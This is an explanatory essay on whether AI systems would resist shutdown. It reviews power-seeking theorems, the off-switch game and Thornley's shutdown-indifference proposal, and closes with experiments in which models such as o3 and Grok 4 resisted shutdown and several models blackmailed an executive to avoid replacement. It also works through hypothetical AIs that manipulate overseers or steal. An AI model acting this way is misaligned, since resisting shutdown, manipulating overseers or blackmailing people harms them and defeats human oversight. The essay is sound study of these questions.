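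1. States with more options tend to have more power. If F(*s*) contains a copy of F(*s*′), then POWER(*s*, γ) ≥most POWER(*s*′, γ).
2. Keeping options open tends to be the best choice. If the paths open after action *a* contain a copy of the paths open after action *b*, then P(*a*) ≥most P(*b*), where P is the probability that an action is optimal.

The second theorem also requires that the agent can reach the states in question only by choosing *a* or *b* now.

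Turner and colleagues add a result about shutdown for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time. Such agents tend not to settle permanently in any one particular state. A robot might pause in the middle of a room, because it can leave again, but it can't leave shutdown, so for most reward functions it does best never to shut down. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost loses thousands of other possible long-run outcomes. Staying alive is therefore best for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

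"Most" can mean much more than half. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli return to a small example from the earlier paper, in which the agent can stay in any of three states besides shutdown. They show that avoiding shutdown is best for at least three-quarters of the shuffled versions, which matches the counting formula with *n* = 3. They add that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

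Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They conjecture, but haven't proved, that agents that care about the distant future would gather resources at the expense of others. They describe one environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They also say that real systems rarely have full information or behave optimally, and that some shuffled versions of a reward function may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good one.

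### From perfect agents to trained ones

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to extend the theorems to AI systems that learn their goals in training. According to Clark's summary of their result in *The Veto Variable* (2026), an agent that has learned a goal consistent with its training will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation.

For example, developers might train a warehouse robot to fetch boxes without it ever going near the room with the off switch. Many goals would make it fetch boxes equally well and differ only in what they would lead it to do in that room. Training cannot select between these goals, so the counting argument applies to whatever training leaves undetermined.

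The result is mathematical, not experimental, and as Clark points out, it assumes that training produces some goal of this kind. It is still closer to real AI than the original theorems, because it doesn't require the agent's goal to be drawn from every possible shuffle.

### What would an AI with random desires do?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia that values every way the world could go at random. He assumes that we have no reason to expect Sia to like one outcome more than another, that Sia is as likely to like any given outcome more than average as less than average, and that knowing how much it likes one outcome doesn't help us predict how much it likes the others.

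Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two courses of action. It might want only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, and stopping to gather resources would delay the milk. But when Sia has three or more options, some are more likely than others to be its first choice, and Gallow finds three biases.

One bias is towards actions that leave less to chance. Suppose the first of three actions has a certain outcome, and each of the others is a coin toss between two outcomes. The value of a coin toss is the average of two random numbers, so it is less likely to be very high. If the outcomes' values follow a bell curve, the certain action is best about 37% of the time and each coin toss about 32%. Gallow doubts that this bias favours self-improvement, because Sia might not know what it would choose once it was cleverer.

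Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it will soon choose between *a* and *b*, and changing its desires would make it choose *a*. If it keeps them, it will get whichever of the two it prefers now. Keeping them therefore gives it the better of two random outcomes, while changing them gives it only one random outcome, so it will keep its desires about two times in three. This assumes that Sia judges both futures by its present desires, which *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* questions.

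The third bias is towards actions that lead to more choices later. If Sia sees ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one, the first prize will be its favourite only one time in ten, so it usually waits. This is the counting argument again, but Gallow points out that the option with more choices may be less safe. He imagines a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Many plans begin with roulette and only one begins with the safe option so, other things being equal, a Sia that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it is much more likely to begin by risking its life.

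Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. An action can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. People who have to pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they seldom choose either. He also proves that if Sia has *n* options, the chance that it picks any given one is at least 1/2^(*n* − 1). If shutdown is one of four options, Sia has at least a 12.5% chance of choosing it. This minimum shrinks quickly as options are added, and with 21 it is less than one in a million.

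A participant in the online discussion of Gallow's earlier draft described a long series of decisions in which an AI can improve its technology early, and argued that most random goals would favour doing so. Gallow answered that more plans might begin by gaining power, but that those plans might also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger. The participant objected that Gallow was comparing whole plans, when instrumental convergence is about first steps. Any two complete plans may be equally likely to be the better one, even though nearly all the best plans begin the same way, for instance by improving technology.

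A simpler example suggests that the participant is right about many ordinary goals. Suppose a robot wants to finish as close as possible to a random spot on a track, up to 100 metres away. It has ten moves of up to one metre each, but it can use the first to fit wheels, which make each later move exactly ten metres. Wheels get it closer to any spot more than 15 metres away, so fitting them is the best first step for 85% of possible targets.

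In Gallow's model, goals are random in the sense that two outcomes that differ by a millimetre are no more alike in value than two that have nothing in common. The robot's goal is different, because a near miss is almost as good as a hit. Goals that people can describe are usually more like the robot's. Making paperclips is one of them, since a million clips are nearly as good as a million and one. General tools such as energy and technology help with goals like these. Gallow's results are therefore strong evidence that convergence doesn't follow from rationality alone, but weaker evidence about the goals that AIs are likely to have.

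In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. He doubts that existing accounts, including the view that promoting a goal means making it more probable, can support dangerous convergence. Suppose an AI has to make a cup of tea and is 99.9% certain to succeed. Raising an army to guard the kettle might increase that to 99.91%. On that view the army would promote the goal, but it doesn't follow that the AI should raise one. For a maximiser, the definition of expected utility settles the question, because the AI compares the whole plan of raising an army with the whole plan of just making tea. Saying only that an army would "help" the AI leaves out this comparison.

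### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power and similar things would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them.
3. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

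In stating the thesis, Bostrom moves from the first claim to the second in a single sentence, but the danger to humanity depends on the third. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want some money, but few would rob a bank for it. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most people find the idea rather unappealing.

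The second claim also doesn't follow from the first. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but that he isn't at all likely to try to become one because the money isn't worth the time it would take.

People who defend the third claim often argue that developers will give AIs the wrong goals. Thorstad replies that a slightly wrong goal isn't enough to make an AI overthrow humanity. An AI that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it wouldn't overthrow humanity to get them to drink more. To do that, it would have to care far too little about people losing power, or have some other goal that could outweigh that loss.

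He accepts that training often rewards the wrong thing. In one simulation, researchers rewarded a program for having few dry tomatoes in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. But he thinks the clearest failures come from very simple systems, while language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, already an old model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

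That answer shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan, but not what it would do if it could carry one out. A paperclip maximiser trying to keep people's trust would also have refused. Tests in which a model acts are better evidence than its answers to hypothetical questions. But Thorstad is right that AIs which understand instructions are less likely to make the mistake in the cancer story, where the machine takes a careless request literally.

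### Can we count goals at all?

Thorstad also objects that the counting method can favour harmless behaviour. Suppose we replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a network of states that the AI can move around in freely but never leave, and in each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 297 states and there are three states outside it where the AI could stay, the counting method makes Dreamland the best choice for 99% of the shuffled goals.

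This result implies that we can make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. The more plausible response is to reject it, presumably because any sensible AI would see that counting twelve sheep is much like counting thirteen, and would value both about equally. But then we can't predict what an AI will do from the number of states on each side, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

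A paperclip maximiser would ignore Dreamland, however many states Dreamland had, because it could make no clips there. A defender of the theorems could argue similarly that the futures open to an AI that keeps running differ in ways that matter for many other goals, such as how much steel there is or how many patients recover, while the states in Dreamland differ only in sheep. This is a good reason to think that staying on serves more goals. But it depends on a judgement about which goals AIs will have, and the theorems were supposed to work without one.

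The other objection is that an AI acts on the goal it has, not on shuffled versions of it. The shuffled versions matter only if the AI could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad gives the example of meeting an old woman who needs help to cross the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have been one. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, helping comes out on top in only a quarter of the shuffles, but he is no more likely to hurt her.

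The best reply to Thorstad comes from Krakovna and Kramar's approach. Training shapes an AI's goals in situations like those it has met, and no AI will have had a real chance to overpower humanity during training. Its goals might therefore be much less predictable when it has that chance than in everyday work. Thorstad could answer that a model trained on most of what people have written has been trained on many descriptions of such situations. Who is right depends on how training shapes goals, which can't be settled by counting possible goals.

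Clark argues that we don't need to know how common different goals are, because an AI can expect to achieve less if people might stop it, whether it makes paperclips or cures patients. But Clark concedes to Gallow that knowing an AI has some incentive to resist doesn't let us predict what it will do unless we also know how strong the incentive is, since resisting might set back its goal more than it helps.

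### What changes when an AI has several goals?

An AI with several goals can still be a maximiser. Its utility function adds up the scores for all its goals, giving each a weight. Survival and resources would usually still be useful to it, so Thorstad's first claim still holds. But taking over might now damage something it values.

Suppose an AI has two goals, each with a score from 0 to 100: curing disease, and leaving people free to run their own lives. By taking over, it could raise the health score from 90 to 100, but the freedom score would fall from 80 to 0. If freedom has weight *w* and health has weight 1 − *w*, taking over is worthwhile only if

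10 × (1 − *w*) > 80 × *w*,

which means that *w* must be below one-ninth, or about 11%. An AI that gave freedom even an eighth of the weight would leave people in charge, for the same reason that Thorstad doesn't rob banks.

Now suppose that the health score has no upper limit, perhaps because it counts every healthy person who will ever live, and that taking over would raise it from 90 to a million. Freedom would then need more than 99.99% of the weight to prevent a takeover. The AI in an earlier example, which valued each human life at a million paperclips and killed everyone anyway, had the same problem. Having several goals therefore helps protect people only if no goal's score can grow large enough to outweigh the rest.

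The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to nation-states, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy all their competitors. One possible reason is that states give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because states also restrain themselves when their rivals can retaliate, and a superintelligence might have no rivals.

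| Claim | AI with one unlimited goal, such as paperclips | AI with several goals |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and resources would be useful | True, with some exceptions | True, with some exceptions |
| The AI would probably pursue them | True when the expected gain is greater than the cost | Often true, but damage to its other goals adds to the cost |
| It would go as far as disempowering humanity | True once it could win at little cost | False if the goals that takeover would damage have enough weight and no other goal can swamp them |

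The answer depends largely on what the AI's goals are. An AI that cares about people's welfare but not their freedom might keep everyone alive and still take control. Clark argues that such an AI would have no reason to remove humanity but could still have a reason to manipulate the few people able to stop it.

Suppose an AI scores each person's welfare from 0 to 1 and adds up the scores of all 8.3 billion people. It expects a total of 6 billion if it keeps running and 5 billion if its ten overseers switch it off, and it thinks there is a 10% chance that they will. Preventing the shutdown would therefore raise the expected total by 100 million points. Manipulating the overseers to prevent it would lower the total by at most ten points, even if it ruined all ten of their lives.

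The AI in this example is sure its plan is better than whatever its overseers would choose. If it thought they would shut it down only when it was making a mistake, it would have a reason to leave the off switch alone.

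## Could an AI be built without these drives?

A maximiser protects itself because it expects more paperclips in futures where it keeps running. A designer could try to change that by giving it a smaller goal, by leaving it unsure what its goal is, or by changing how it compares a future in which people switch it off with one in which they don't.

### Smaller goals

An AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips might keep rechecking them, as Bostrom noted. Suppose its utility is 1 if there are at least 32 good clips and 0 otherwise. After making and counting them, it might be 99% sure that it has succeeded. A second count could make it 99.9% sure and a third 99.99%, and each count would raise its expected utility a little. It would also have a reason to keep running, so that it could replace any bent clip it found.

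Penalising the AI for what it uses could stop this. If each count lowered its utility by 0.005, a second count would still be worthwhile because it adds 0.009, but a third would not because it adds only 0.0009. The penalty would have to cover everything the AI might use, including things its designers hadn't thought of.

A *satisficer* accepts a plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. If "good enough" means a 95% chance of making 32 paperclips, buying some wire and bending it will normally work. But seizing a wire factory might also meet that standard, so the AI's choice may depend on which plan it considers first. A threshold can also give the AI a reason to resist shutdown. If there is a 10% chance that the owner will switch it off before it finishes, a plan that leaves that risk unchanged has at most a 90% chance of success, so only plans that make shutdown less likely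 can reach 95%.

A time limit helps more, because it removes the AI's reason to keep running after the deadline. But until the deadline, the AI is still an ordinary maximiser. If the deadline is midnight, it would resist a shutdown at noon and burn next year's fuel before then to make one more clip. It would also be useless for long projects.

Designers could also subtract a penalty for side effects from the AI's score, but a simple penalty can fail badly. Suppose a small workshop would make 1,000 clips and do 2 units of damage, while taking over the world's industry would make a billion clips and do a million units. With a penalty of 400 clips per unit, the workshop scores 200 and the takeover scores 600 million. Raising the penalty to 500 makes the workshop no longer worthwhile, but the takeover remains worthwhile until the penalty reaches 1,000, so no fixed charge per unit allows the workshop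 and prevents the takeover. A fixed limit on total damage would work better, if someone could define damage in a way that a clever machine couldn't evade.

### An AI that isn't sure what we want

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the *off-switch game*. In it, an AI wants whatever a particular person wants, but doesn't know exactly what that is. The AI can take an action it is considering, switch itself off, or defer by waiting while the person decides whether to switch it off.

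Suppose the AI thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +1 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −1, and that the person knows which.

| The AI's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | +1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | +1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Deferring is best because the person will stop the action only if it is bad. If the AI were certain the action was good, it would expect +1 whether it deferred or not, so it would go ahead if waiting took any time. A paperclip maximiser is in this position because it has no doubt about its goal.

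Real people make mistakes. If the action is good with probability *p*, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability *ε*, deferring is worth

*p*(1 − *ε*) − (1 − *p*)*ε* = *p* − *ε*,

while going ahead is worth 2*p* − 1. Deferring is better than going ahead only if *ε* is less than 1 − *p*, so the person must be wrong less often than the AI would be. In the example, the AI would defer to someone who was wrong up to 40% of the time. An AI that was 99% sure would defer only to someone who was wrong less than 1% of the time.

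An AI that grows more confident as it learns will defer less to people. This may be fine if it has learned what they value, but it will also stop deferring if it becomes sure of something false, which is when people most need the off switch. The AI also has to be uncertain about the right thing. If it were unsure only whether people wanted steel or brass paperclips, it might ask which metal to use but never whether to stop.

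*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies what happens when an AI and a person each know things the other doesn't. Giving either of them more information can make the AI defer to the person more or less. In an extreme case, where the AI can see whether its proposed action is good and the person can only guess, the AI serves the person best by never asking. It goes ahead when the action is good and switches itself off when it is bad. But the paper warns that the game's payoffs may not capture everything the person cares about, so an AI that avoids shutdown to get a higher payoff could still be a concern.

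*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a broader game in which an AI assists a person. When the person orders a shutdown, the AI should always have a better option than blocking it. With "non-Archimedean" utilities, no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. If obeying a shutdown order ranked above making paperclips in this way, even 10³⁰ paperclips couldn't outweigh it.

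### Making the AI indifferent to shutdown

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues used the word *corrigible* for an AI that accepts correction. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four conditions. The AI should:

1. tolerate or help with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
2. not manipulate or deceive them;
3. tend to repair safety measures that break;
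4. preserve their ability to correct it as it develops.

*Human Control* (2023) divides the shutdown problem into three steps. The AI acts, the person decides whether to ask for a shutdown, and the AI decides whether to obey. An AI could ignore the request or hide a fault so that the request never comes. The paper counts an AI as shut down only if any agents working for it have stopped too.

One way to remove the incentive to resist shutdown is to give the AI as much utility for being switched off as it would get from staying on. In an earlier example, an AI would make 20 million clips if it stayed on and none if it didn't. If its utility function also credited it with 20 million clips for a shutdown, it would have nothing to gain by resisting. Stuart Armstrong proposed a correcting term of this sort. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *The shutdown problem* (2024), thinks the approach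 shows some promise, but notes that Soares and colleagues found several ways it can fail.

One problem with Armstrong's design is that the AI has no reason to keep its off switch working. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, says that Armstrong's agents behave as if they were certain that nobody would shut them down. If the wire in the switch could be made into three paperclips, the AI would have a reason to remove the wire. It would also begin a 20-year project the day before a planned shutdown.

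If the credit were 21 million clips instead of 20 million, the AI would try to get itself switched off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a 2016 design by Martin and colleagues for an AI that shuts itself down as soon as it can. Such an AI doesn't resist shutdown, but it wouldn't do much useful work. If it couldn't reach its own switch, it might also do something alarming to make people press it. Thorstad is less worried about AIs that seek shutdown, since we might want an AI to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

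### Thornley's theorems

Thornley proved three theorems about how hard it is to build a useful AI that neither resists nor seeks shutdown. The first is that an AI will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the button unpressed, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers it pressed. The proof depends on the first six assumptions in this table, and a designer might try to change any of them. Completeness, in the last row, is an assumption of the other two theorems.

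| Assumption about the AI | Thornley's view of dropping it |
|---|---|
| Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available | Armstrong's correcting term does this, with the problems described above |
| It thinks at least one step ahead | An AI that didn't would hardly be useful |
| It doesn't mind tampering with the button for its own sake | Training might make it mind, but we couldn't be sure it would mind enough in every situation |
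| If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't care how probability is divided between them | Perhaps possible, but it is hard to see how this would help |
| If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C | Perhaps possible, but it is hard to see how this would help |
| It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers | Sensible action under uncertainty seems to require this |
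| It can rank any two options, or else finds them exactly equal (*completeness*) | The most promising one to drop, and the basis of his own proposal |

The second theorem explains why an AI will often care about the button. If an AI can rank all possible futures, any two it has no preference between are exactly tied, and the slightest improvement to either breaks the tie. Thornley imagines an AI that discovers facts and could find between zero and five of them, whether its life is short or long. That gives 36 pairs of a short life and a long one, of which at most six can be ties. In the other 30 or more, the AI has a preference, so it may have a reason to interfere with the button.

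According to the third theorem, an AI that will sometimes give up a little now for more later will also sometimes give up a little now to control the button later. The more patient the AI is, the more it will give up for that control. The theorem would not apply to an AI with no patience, but such an AI would never invest resources for a later gain.

Thorstad doesn't dispute the proof of the first theorem, but he argues that the theorem leaves out the person's request, because it describes what an AI prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. He compares the AI to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so the AI has the same reason to defer as in the off-switch game. An AI that cared about people's wishes would also mind tampering with the button after such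 a request, which violates the third assumption in the table.

Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show that real AIs would resist a desperate request to stop. Thornley argues that it is hard to make an AI that always does what we want, but an AI could fall well short of that and still not want to kill everyone. A paperclip maximiser, however, would learn from such a request that somebody was about to press the shutdown button.

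### Comparing only futures of the same length

Thornley proposes dropping completeness and illustrates the idea with ice cream. You might prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint, yet have no preference between pistachio and either one. Your lack of preference between pistachio and plain mint can't be an exact tie, because adding the chips would have broken it.

He wants AIs to treat the length of their lives this way. Such an AI can prefer one future to another if it is shut down at the same time in both, but it has no preference between futures in which it is shut down at different times, however good or bad they are. He calls this "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is one possible life of the AI.

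In his main example, the AI cares only about paperclips. Resisting shutdown uses resources that could have made one clip, but makes the AI much more likely to last two steps instead of one.

| | If it lasts one step | If it lasts two steps | Expected clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 clip (90% likely) | 3 clips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 clips (10% likely) | 2 clips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

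An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because it expects 1.8 clips from resisting and only 1.2 from allowing it. Thornley's AI compares the two plans separately for each lifespan, ignoring how likely each lifespan is. Allowing shutdown gives it one more clip whether it lasts one step or two, so it allows shutdown. In general, it never gives up clips to make one lifespan more likely than another.

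Thornley argues that this AI could still be useful. It would act roughly as you might if you were certain you could not change when you would die. You would still save money and look both ways before crossing the road, because you might be injured. "Shutdown" here means receiving a particular signal, so a robot that wanted to collect rubbish would still have a reason to avoid being hit by a car.

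An AI with Thornley's design might still build its factory on top of its off switch because that was the best site. Thornley answers that this would be an accident, and that people could install several switches so that the AI would be very unlikely to block them all. But if taking over all farmland would make more clips whether the AI lasted one year or fifty, the AI would have a reason to take it, and everyone who could press a switch might starve. Thornley's design gives people the chance to stop such an AI early, but they still have to notice what it is doing.

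An AI could also commit itself in advance to resisting shutdown. Thornley imagines one that will achieve more in a long life if a coin lands heads than if it lands tails. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will block its shutdown only after heads. A larger share of its long lives will then follow heads, which in his example raises the average value of a long life from 2.5 to 3.3. The AI therefore builds the robot, even though it would never use resources to resist shutdown after seeing the coin. Thornley expects this to be rare, because such commitments are difficult and use up resources.

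Developers train AIs in this way by giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, and by preventing them from seeing or remembering their earlier choices. An AI then does best by choosing the length at random. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested the method on agents that collect coins on a small grid and can press a button to make the game last longer. According to Thorstad, the trained agents came close to the best possible scores, both for choosing evenly between lengths and for collecting coins in the time they had. The work also covers language models.

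These results show that agents can learn to choose a length at random in a simple game, but not that a powerful AI would let people shut it down every time. Thornley argues that a competent AI that had learned this would do so, because in the real world it could never be certain how long it would last, and it would have no reason to give up anything for a change it didn't care about. Nobody can yet test that argument on an AI powerful enough to stop us from shutting it down.

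### Would a clever AI repair its own preferences?

Omohundro claims that self-improving AIs will come to behave like maximisers, however they start out, because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. The standard illustration is a *money pump*, in which an AI prefers a factory by the river to one on the hill, one on the hill to one at the harbour, and one at the harbour to one by the river. If it will give up 1,000 clips for any move it prefers, it can move from the river to the harbour, then to the hill, and back to the river, ending where it started with 3,000 fewer clips.

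1. It starts at the harbour and pays 1,000 clips to move to the hill.
2. It pays another 1,000 to move to the river.
3. It pays another 1,000 to move to the harbour.

It is back where it started, but with 3,000 fewer clips, and it is ready to repeat the cycle. An AI that noticed this would have a reason to make its preferences consistent.

An AI like Thornley's, whose preferences are incomplete rather than circular, could also end up worse off. Suppose someone prefers mint chocolate chip to plain mint, but has no preference between either of them and pistachio. They might swap mint chocolate chip for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with a flavour they like less than the one they started with. If they toss a coin to decide each swap, this happens a quarter of the time.

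One reply is that an AI with inconsistent preferences loses only if somebody offers it trades that exploit them. Bostrom makes a similar point about inconsistent beliefs, which a clever bookmaker can exploit. An agent that doesn't expect to meet such bookmakers, or that refuses to bet, loses little by leaving its beliefs inconsistent, and correcting every inconsistency takes effort.

Thornley replies that an AI can make a plan and stick to it. If it has traded mint chocolate chip for pistachio, it can refuse to trade the pistachio for plain mint. Some philosophers call this irrational, because what you choose now shouldn't depend on what you turned down earlier. Thornley answers that a designer only needs to know whether an AI can choose this way, and it clearly can.

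He admits that his AIs would be vulnerable to another kind of money pump, because they break independence, a standard rule of expected utility theory. They might therefore want to change their own preferences. He expects that to be difficult and to take a lot of resources. He thinks an AI that didn't care about its own lifespan would use the method that took the fewest resources, and that people would probably notice. This is a weaker defence, since it relies on people watching closely.

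Even if Omohundro is right, an AI that made its preferences consistent wouldn't necessarily become dangerous. The factory-moving AI could solve its problem by settling on the riverside site, without starting to want an unlimited number of paperclips. An AI that wanted above all to obey instructions could also have consistent preferences.

### What would a safe design cost?

Thorstad argues that Thornley's method makes AIs much less useful. In one version of the coin game, an agent has two moves, but pressing the button gives it three more. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect both coins. An agent trained by Thornley's method presses it only about half the time. If a short game were worth one coin and a long one 1,000, the ordinary agent would collect 1,000 coins, while Thornley's would average about 500. If there were ten equally likely lengths and the longest game held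 nearly all the coins, Thornley's agent would miss about 90% of them. Thorstad says Cullen and colleagues recognise the problem. Their measure of usefulness compares an agent with the best it could do in a game of the same length, so it doesn't count what the agent loses by choosing a short game.

The coin game probably exaggerates the drawback, because the agent can be sure how long the game will last. Thornley expects that an AI at work in the world would always be unsure how long it would last, and so wouldn't choose at random. But it still wouldn't sacrifice anything to last longer, and it could lose a lot as a result. In one of Thornley's own examples, an AI is trying to increase its user's bank balance. It can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it will make another $100 if people don't shut it down after that.

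| | If people shut it down | If they don't | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 (1% likely) | $101 (99% likely) | $100 |
| Steal | $2 (99% likely) | $102 (1% likely) | $3 |

Stealing is $1 better in both columns, so the AI steals, and its user ends up with $97 less on average.

Thorstad compares this to a bad argument for not paying tax. You will either go to jail or not, and in both cases you will be richer if you haven't paid. The argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had already answered a similar objection. The tax-dodger is wrong because he would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. Thornley's AI has no preference between a short life and a long one, so it isn't failing by its own standards. This answer defends the AI's reasoning, but the user still loses the money.

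Thornley argues that people can deal with this drawback by shutting the AI down and retraining it. If they teach it to dislike breaking the law, so that the theft counts for $0 instead of $2, working becomes the better option in both columns. They would have to get its attitude to shutdown right on the first attempt, but could correct everything else later. This is an advantage over a maximiser that fights back, provided people can survive the AI's mistakes.

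How much performance is worth giving up depends on how likely an AI would be to resist without these measures. Thorstad thinks the case for expecting catastrophic resistance is weak, so developers may be giving up performance for protection they don't need. For the imaginary paperclip maximiser, almost any loss of output would be worth accepting, but developers still might not accept it. Thornley warns that if AIs that allow shutdown are less useful, some companies may build more useful ones that don't.

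## Do current AI systems protect themselves?

Today's most capable AI systems are large language models, which get their goals very differently from a paperclip maximiser. A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, mostly written by people. The model can then continue almost any kind of document, such as a tax form or a villain's monologue. The developer then uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and an automatic process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Neither stage writes a utility function into the model. The goals it pursues depend heavily on its instructions, so the same model can argue for a client in one conversation and against him in the next.

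Reinforcement learning may still push a model part of the way towards being a maximiser. Palisade Research, an American group that studies AI risks, suggests that training on mathematics and coding may teach a model to get round obstacles, including some of its instructions, because such training mainly rewards a correct final answer (cited in Chin, 2026, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*). During a long job, such a model might treat a shutdown as another obstacle, even though its goal would last only as long as the job.

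### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade gave 13 models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

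Instructions made a large difference to how often the models resisted shutdown. When the user told them to comply, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in only 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when the instruction made it explicit that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, but fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

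Thorstad finds the original high rates unsurprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think a shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this explanation in 2025 by rebuilding the experiment. They used a stricter measure, counting a run as compliant only if the model allowed the shutdown immediately, without looking around first. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. Warning the model that it should allow any shutdown raised the figure to 84%. When the instructions put shutdown above everything else and explained how to comply, the figure reached 100%.

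Gemini's written reasoning helps to explain the change. Among the runs where Gemini failed to comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in a third of those without a warning and 89% of those with one. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the clear instructions, in 500 runs each. All three models complied every time when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers, which is hard to explain if they valued survival for its own sake.

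A model that complies with shutdown in all 1,000 test runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 failures in a million shutdowns.

There is also a dispute about whether the clear instructions removed the model's reason to keep running or only outweighed it. Suppose a model acts as if finishing the problems were worth 10 points, an unclear instruction to allow shutdown 4 points, and a clear one 50. The model resists the unclear instruction and complies with the clear one, but its 10-point reason to keep running is the same in both cases. A job worth 100 points would outweigh even the clear instruction. If this is how the model behaves, the experiment fits Omohundro's argument very well, since his chess robot also resists only because it has games to win.

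The more hopeful reading is that people could rank a model's goals by telling it which comes first, which nobody could do with a paperclip maximiser. This control would be reliable only if the model kept giving priority to the top-ranked instruction, however important the task became.

TRT World reports that Palisade also found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again after a shutdown. This fits the rule for when a maximiser resists, though it may also sound like fear of death. A model that might be restarted could still finish the problems later, so a permanent shutdown would set the task back further. In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's version, models given clear instructions complied every time, even after learning that their developers would wipe them and install a newer model.

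### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations. He gives four reasons why this is weak evidence that future AIs would resist when shutting them down was the only way to prevent a catastrophe:

1. The task involved no catastrophe, or any significant harm.
2. It was a single study of a single task.
3. The problem lay largely with one model out of thirteen, Grok 4, which other research had already rated as unusually risky.
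4. Clearer instructions, or an explanation of why the shutdown was necessary, removed the resistance.

The first objection is right, and better experiments can only partly answer it, because no one can run a test that involves a real catastrophe. The second is weaker now that other groups have found related behaviour in other tasks. Palisade has also tested a robot, and Chin reports that it showed some resistance, which instructions reduced but did not eliminate.

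The third objection holds only for runs in which the user asked for compliance. Without that request, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. The fourth objection is the strongest because it shows that the behaviour was easy to change, but an instruction protects people only if somebody has thought of the right one in advance.

### Blackmail and a threatened replacement

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several companies. According to Chin, each model had an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's emails. In the best-known version, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down later that day. Several models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

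Anthropic also reported, in a summary reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), that models from every major developer it tested showed at least some willingness to behave this way. The behaviour included corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could have led to someone's death. Anthropic attributed it to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion. Directly instructing the models not to blackmail anyone or leak information reduced such behaviour but did not eliminate it.

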